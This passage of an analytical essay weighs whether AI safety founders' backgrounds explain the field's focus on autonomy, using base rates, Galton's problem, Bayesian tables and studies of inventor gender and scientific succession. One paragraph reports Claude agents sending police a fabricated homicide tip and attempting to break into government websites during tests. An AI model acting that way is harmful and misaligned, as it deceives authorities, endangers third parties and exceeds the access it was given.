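The difference in emphasis is real, but part of it arises because people sort writers into fields by what they worry about. A programmer who worried in 2010 about how the police would use face recognition would have counted as a critic of surveillance, even if she resembled Yudkowsky in every other way.

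The founders also differed, mainly in politics and employment, but two small groups nearly always differ in something. Suppose someone compares the ten older founders with Yudkowsky and Bostrom on 20 unrelated traits, each of which half of all people have. Luck alone has about a 43 percent chance of producing at least one trait that eight or more of the ten have and both AI safety founders lack, or the reverse. Politics is a more plausible explanation than a trait picked at random, because people had reason to expect it to matter before they looked. But a critic who finds the difference first and then explains why it matters has much weaker evidence than one who predicted it.

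### Four rival explanations

The hardest premise to defend is that nothing else explains the contrast. The machines themselves could also explain it. Before the microprocessor, as Müller notes, computers were so big and expensive that only large corporations, research centers and public bodies used them, and most of the first ones depended on military money. In 1965, asking what computers might do to people meant in practice asking what those organizations might do with them. Wiener had thought Dubarle's governing machine far too crude to take control by itself.

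Machines are no longer so crude. On 9 October 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed several unintended actions by its Claude models. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes a model assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Anthropic had told it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms. The model found a page about an unsolved murder and sent the police a tip, writing that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" in the area, though the page gave no description. The tip ended up as spam and nobody investigated it, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable." Moon's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*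 (2026) covers the same disclosures.

This was a mild autonomy danger. The tip was unwanted and nobody noticed it for weeks, but it did little harm, and Anthropic could still cut off live internet access for its internal tests. Anthropic also assessed other incidents that happened during cybersecurity exercises. It judged that its models had acted in misaligned ways but had kept trying to solve the exercises they were given, except for some that tried to stop the task. It found no attempt to conceal anything. These agents are a long way from taking over a country. Still, no machine in 1950 could have found the form and filled it in, so a person with exactly Wiener's background would have more reason to worry about autonomy today.

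The state of technology can explain why most early writers ignored autonomy, but it explains much less about why the founders of AI safety took it so seriously. I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965, and Yudkowsky became afraid of superhuman AI in the early 2000s, when no program could do what Claude did in Philadelphia. Both were thinking about machines they expected. Their backgrounds may partly explain their concern, and so may Good's argument, which doesn't depend on any existing machine.

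Better machines also don't always draw attention away from power. Wiener wrote in the preface to the second edition of *Cybernetics* that automata had "come into their own" and that the social dangers he had warned of had grown more visible with them. Many of those dangers concerned employers and armies. AI safety's recent turn toward questions of power also came while AI agents were improving quickly.

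The period may also have shaped these concerns. Müller connects the critical view of technology in the 1960s with nuclear weapons, the political left and, a little later, the Club of Rome's 1972 report on the limits to economic growth. Vietnam and Watergate gave Americans further reasons to distrust powerful institutions. But Wiener had already warned about the concentration of power in 1947, and Clarke described dataveillance in 1988, in another country. Good's paper on runaway machines appeared a year after *One-Dimensional Man*, so both kinds of concern were published within a few years of each other. The period probably had more effect on how many people listened than on what the writers feared. Westin published *Privacy and Freedom* in 1967, years before Watergate helped persuade Congress to pass a privacy law.

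Some of the concerns are much older than these events. Müller mentions a Prussian postal order of 1712 that protected the privacy of letters. When people first wrote about data banks, they already had laws, habits and examples for thinking about who may read whose files, but nobody had comparable experience of machines with goals of their own. Concerns about power therefore had an advantage in any early discussion of computers, whoever took part.

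Funders could also influence what a field fears. A founder's employer is part of his background, but later donors would be a separate influence. Public money sometimes paid for criticism of technical control. In West Germany, the physicist Weizsäcker became founding director of a Max Planck Institute for research into life in a scientific and technical world, which Habermas co-directed from 1971. Müller takes this as a sign that major state funders thought the subject deserved its own institute. A sudden loss of funding would be a better test of whether funders set a field's emphasis. Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business collapsed in November 2022, soon after he had committed large sums to AI safety and related causes. If funders do set the emphasis, the people who had relied on him should have changed their subjects to suit their next funders.

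Researchers' academic discipline is hard to separate from their background because their training usually decides which discipline they join. But the discipline keeps influencing them afterward. Suppose a sociologist and a programmer both study a welfare office's fraud program. The sociologist interviews applicants because her journal publishes interviews, and the programmer measures error rates because he needs numbers for his conference. Even if they started with the same fears, after ten years she knows a great deal about officials and he about errors.

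People who change disciplines could help separate the two. Philip Agre trained in artificial intelligence, but his work on surveillance matched his later field better than his training. He may have changed fields because his concerns had already changed, though, so his case doesn't settle which came first.

None of the four rival explanations accounts for the whole contrast, but each plausibly accounts for some of it. The premise that only the founders explain the difference is therefore false, and the comparison can't show how much of the remaining difference is due to them.

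### Choosing cases by their result

The comparison also suffers from selection on the outcome, because it includes only earlier traditions that stressed power. Testing whether founders caused that emphasis would require comparing these traditions with others that lacked it.

Suppose a historian collects 100 writers on computing who put power first, and finds that 80 of them were on the left. To learn whether their politics is related to their fear of power, she also needs 100 writers who put something else first. If 20 of those were on the left, being on the left is associated with fearing power. But if 80 were, people who wrote about computers were mostly on the left whatever they feared, and their politics doesn't predict whether they put power first. Her first 100 writers look the same in both cases, so adding another 500 who put power first wouldn't help her tell which is true.

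Cases chosen in this way can still refute a claim that allows no exceptions. Wiener, Weizenbaum and Nygaard, for example, show that technical training doesn't always lead to a fear of runaway machines. But such cases can't show whether the training makes that fear twice as likely or has no effect. The matched pairs reduce this problem but don't remove it, because someone still had to choose them.

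### How many traditions are there really?

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a study of marriage and descent in about 350 societies to the Anthropological Institute in London, arguing that certain customs tended to occur together. Francis Galton, who chaired the meeting, asked how many of the societies were independent of one another. If one people had copied its customs from another, Tylor had counted one case twice. Anthropologists still call this Galton's problem.

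The traditions that feared computing as an instrument of power were not fully independent of one another either. Weizenbaum alone connects four of them, since he drew on Wiener and Horkheimer, helped Noble, and sat on the federal committee on personal records. Braverman and Marcuse both drew on Marx. Wiener and Horkheimer probably reached their views separately, since Wiener was writing *Cybernetics* in the year Horkheimer published *Eclipse of Reason*.

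A formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If *n* cases have an average correlation of *r* with one another, they carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. Five traditions with a correlation of 0.5 would count as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent cases. A correlation of 0.25 gives 2.5. Nobody has measured the correlation, and the formula was made for numbers rather than schools of thought. But it shows how much weaker the evidence from several agreeing traditions becomes if they influenced one another.

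The later traditions still provide some evidence despite their borrowing, because people choose what to borrow. Samuel read Wiener and McCarthy read Weizenbaum, but neither adopted the fears he read about. A reader's background may affect which warnings seem convincing. Yudkowsky and Bostrom knew each other's work, so AI safety also counts as a single case.

### How much each observation should count

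Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that founders decide a field's emphasis and that the machines of the day decide it, and that, to keep the arithmetic simple, one of the two must be right. The middle columns below give invented percentages for the chance of each observation under each explanation.

| Observation | If founders decide | If machines decide | New probability that founders decide |
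|---|---|---|---|
| A tradition from the age of mainframes stresses power | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| A founder changes emphasis as machines improve | 10% | 50% | 17% |
| A founder keeps the same emphasis as machines improve | 90% | 50% | 64% |

The first result is 0.9 divided by the sum of 0.9 and 0.8. The reader's confidence rises only from 50 to 53 percent because both explanations made the outcome likely. Critics of institutions would stress power, but so would anyone who saw that only a government or a big company could afford a mainframe. Five independent traditions would raise the reader's confidence to 64 percent. If the traditions borrowed from each other so much that they count as only 1.7 independent ones, it would rise only to 55 percent.

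A founder who changes emphasis while his background stays the same is much more informative, because such a change is more likely under one explanation than the other. Even after five independent traditions, one such founder would lower the reader's estimate from 64 percent to 26 percent.

Wiener is the obvious candidate for a higher estimate. He gave autonomy more weight once machines could learn, but the change was only partial. A believer in the founder claim would not have been very surprised by it, so 10 percent is too low. At 25 percent, Wiener's case alone would lower the reader's confidence in the claim from 50 to 33 percent, instead of to 17.

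Counting only the founder who changed emphasis would also be unfair. By the table's figures, three founders who kept their emphasis as machines improved would slightly outweigh one who did not. Weizenbaum was still warning mainly about institutions in 1985, but he is weak evidence for the founder claim. His argument had always allowed for more intelligent machines, so better ones gave him little reason to change it. A proper count would include every founder who lived through a relevant improvement in machines and record what each stressed before and after.

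### Measured effects of researchers' backgrounds

Evidence that backgrounds influence researchers in other fields would make it easier to accept that the same causes shaped AI safety. Economists and management scholars have measured the influence of background with far more cases than the history of computing offers.

In The Conversation's *Too few women get to invent*, Rembrand Koning describes a study he published in 2021 with John-Paul Ferguson and Sampsa Samila. They used software from the National Library of Medicine to classify 441,504 American medical patents from 1976 to 2010 by whether they focused on women's health, men's health or neither. Women's inventions were 35 percent more likely than men's to benefit women's health. Mostly male teams produced more inventions for men than for women in 34 of the 35 years. Koning and his coauthors estimated that equal numbers of male and female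 inventors would have produced about 6,500 more inventions focused on women, an increase of 12 percent.

A 35 percent effect is large for a whole field but small for any one inventor. If 100 patents by men include 10 that focus on women's health, 100 by women would include 13 or 14. Whether the inventor was a man or a woman, the best guess about any one patent would still be that it focused on something else.

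Koning, Samila and Ferguson explain how they reached such figures in *Female Inventors and Inventions* (2019), an earlier version of the research. They inferred inventors' sex from first names, and accepted a name only if at least 95 percent of people with it were of one sex. They treated the first inventor listed as the leader. Teams that included women were 19 percent more likely to produce patents focused on women, and teams led by women were 26 percent more likely. They measured patents focused on men separately, in case women did more work in which a patient's sex matters.

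These are correlations, and women who already want to study endometriosis may be more likely to go into medical research. *Inventor Gender and the Direction of Invention* (Koning, Samila and Ferguson, 2020) dealt with part of this problem by accounting for differences between diseases, technologies and years. When the share of female inventors in a research area rose by 10 percentage points, the share of patents focused on women rose by 1.2 points. This increase appeared only when more women led teams, not when more women held supporting roles.

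That result is the best support in this research for the founder claim, because it suggests that a person's background affects the work more when that person is in charge. But a team leader can assign work to people in the same laboratory, while a founder of AI safety would have to influence people he had never met, twenty years later. Koning and colleagues also limited their argument to medicine, where differences between bodies matter directly, and wrote in 2019 that they would not make it "for innovation as a whole."

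Researchers can also change what they study when the people around them change. Truffa and Wong (2024), in *Undergraduate Gender Diversity and the Direction of Scientific Research*, studied 76 American universities that had admitted only men and began admitting women between 1960 and 1990. They could compare the universities because the change came in different years. If one admitted women in 1969 and another in 1975, the second's research in 1972 shows what the first might have done without the change. The decision to admit women had little to do with professors' interests. Applications were falling, and Yale's president told alumni in 1967 that the question was "what can women do for Yale."

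Truffa and Wong counted papers with words such as "female," "woman" or "mother" in the title or abstract. Three to six years after a university admitted women, its researchers were publishing 44 percent more such papers. Changes in the proportion of men and women on the faculty explained only 6 percent of the increase. Researchers who had been there before women were admitted, most of them men, published 57 percent more of these papers a year than they otherwise would have.

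This could have happened in several ways. Universities began to offer more courses on gender, and professors wrote more papers with female colleagues. In psychology, where undergraduates often serve as subjects, the increase came mainly in experiments. A psychologist who had tested only young men could now compare them with young women.

The men in this study had the same sex, training and upbringing as before, but their work changed. This counts against the strongest form of the founder claim, in which background determines a field's emphasis. It gives some support to the idea that the mix of people in a field matters, since newcomers can influence those already there. However, the increase started from only about 3 percent of papers in the relevant fields. Some papers on subjects unrelated to gender counted because they reported results for each sex separately. The main analysis also left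 out mathematics, engineering and computer science, the fields closest to AI safety, because so few of their papers concern gender.

Neither line of research shows whether prominent people keep a field on their chosen course. The physicist Max Planck thought they did, and remarked that new truths become accepted when their opponents die. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested this with 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. They looked for papers similar in content to each scientist's own to identify 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had worked, and compared these with 31,142 subfields of similar scientists who were still alive.

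After a star died, former collaborators published 20.7 percent fewer papers in the subfield, while people who had never worked with the star published 8.6 percent more. The newcomers mostly came from outside the subfield. They worked on its main questions but drew on different and more recent research, and their papers were disproportionately likely to be among the most cited.

The stars rarely kept outsiders away by controlling money or journals. Only three of the 452 had sat on the panels that review federal grant applications in their last five years, and three more had edited journals. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a famous scientist in the scientist's own field. Fewer of them entered when the star's close collaborators held influential positions, though Azoulay and colleagues treat this as a correlation, not proof of a cause.

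This is good evidence that a few people can influence the direction of a field, which the founder claim requires. It isn't evidence that their backgrounds explain the direction they chose, because the study compares subfields before and after a scientist's death and doesn't examine why that scientist had preferred one approach. Total output also didn't rise, since the newcomers wrote correspondingly less elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields organized differently from the life sciences, and AI safety grew up partly on web forums, where an outsider could reply to Yudkowsky without a grant or a laboratory.

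All three lines of research measure what people work on, which is not quite the same as what they fear. A researcher may work on misalignment because he can program, while believing that dictators are the greater danger. The studies also don't examine transhumanism, employers or political experience, the parts of background that critics of AI safety mention most. They make it plausible that background had some effect on AI safety, but don't measure how much.

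### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

Even a complete explanation of why AI safety's founders feared misalignment would not show whether they were right. Judging a belief true or false by its origin is known as the genetic fallacy. Suppose a woman whose grandfather drowned in a flood fears that the dam above her village will burst. Her neighbors can explain her fear by his death, but they would have to inspect the dam to find out whether it is sound.

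The same applies to the critics of power, as Weizenbaum told McCarthy. To find out whether a computer system helps an employer control workers, somebody has to examine the system, as Kelley did when she surveyed factories.

How someone formed a view matters when other people have to rely on that person's judgment. If a thermometer is stuck at 20 degrees, its reading is no evidence of the room's temperature, even if it happens to be correct. Similarly, if Yudkowsky would have predicted disaster whatever he had learned about AI, his confidence would not be evidence of danger. Other people could still check the steps of his argument, such as whether training can give a system a goal its makers never intended. His estimate of the probability of disaster would be much harder to check, so evidence about how he formed it is more useful. The same applies to an estimate from a critic who would have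 dismissed the danger regardless of the evidence.
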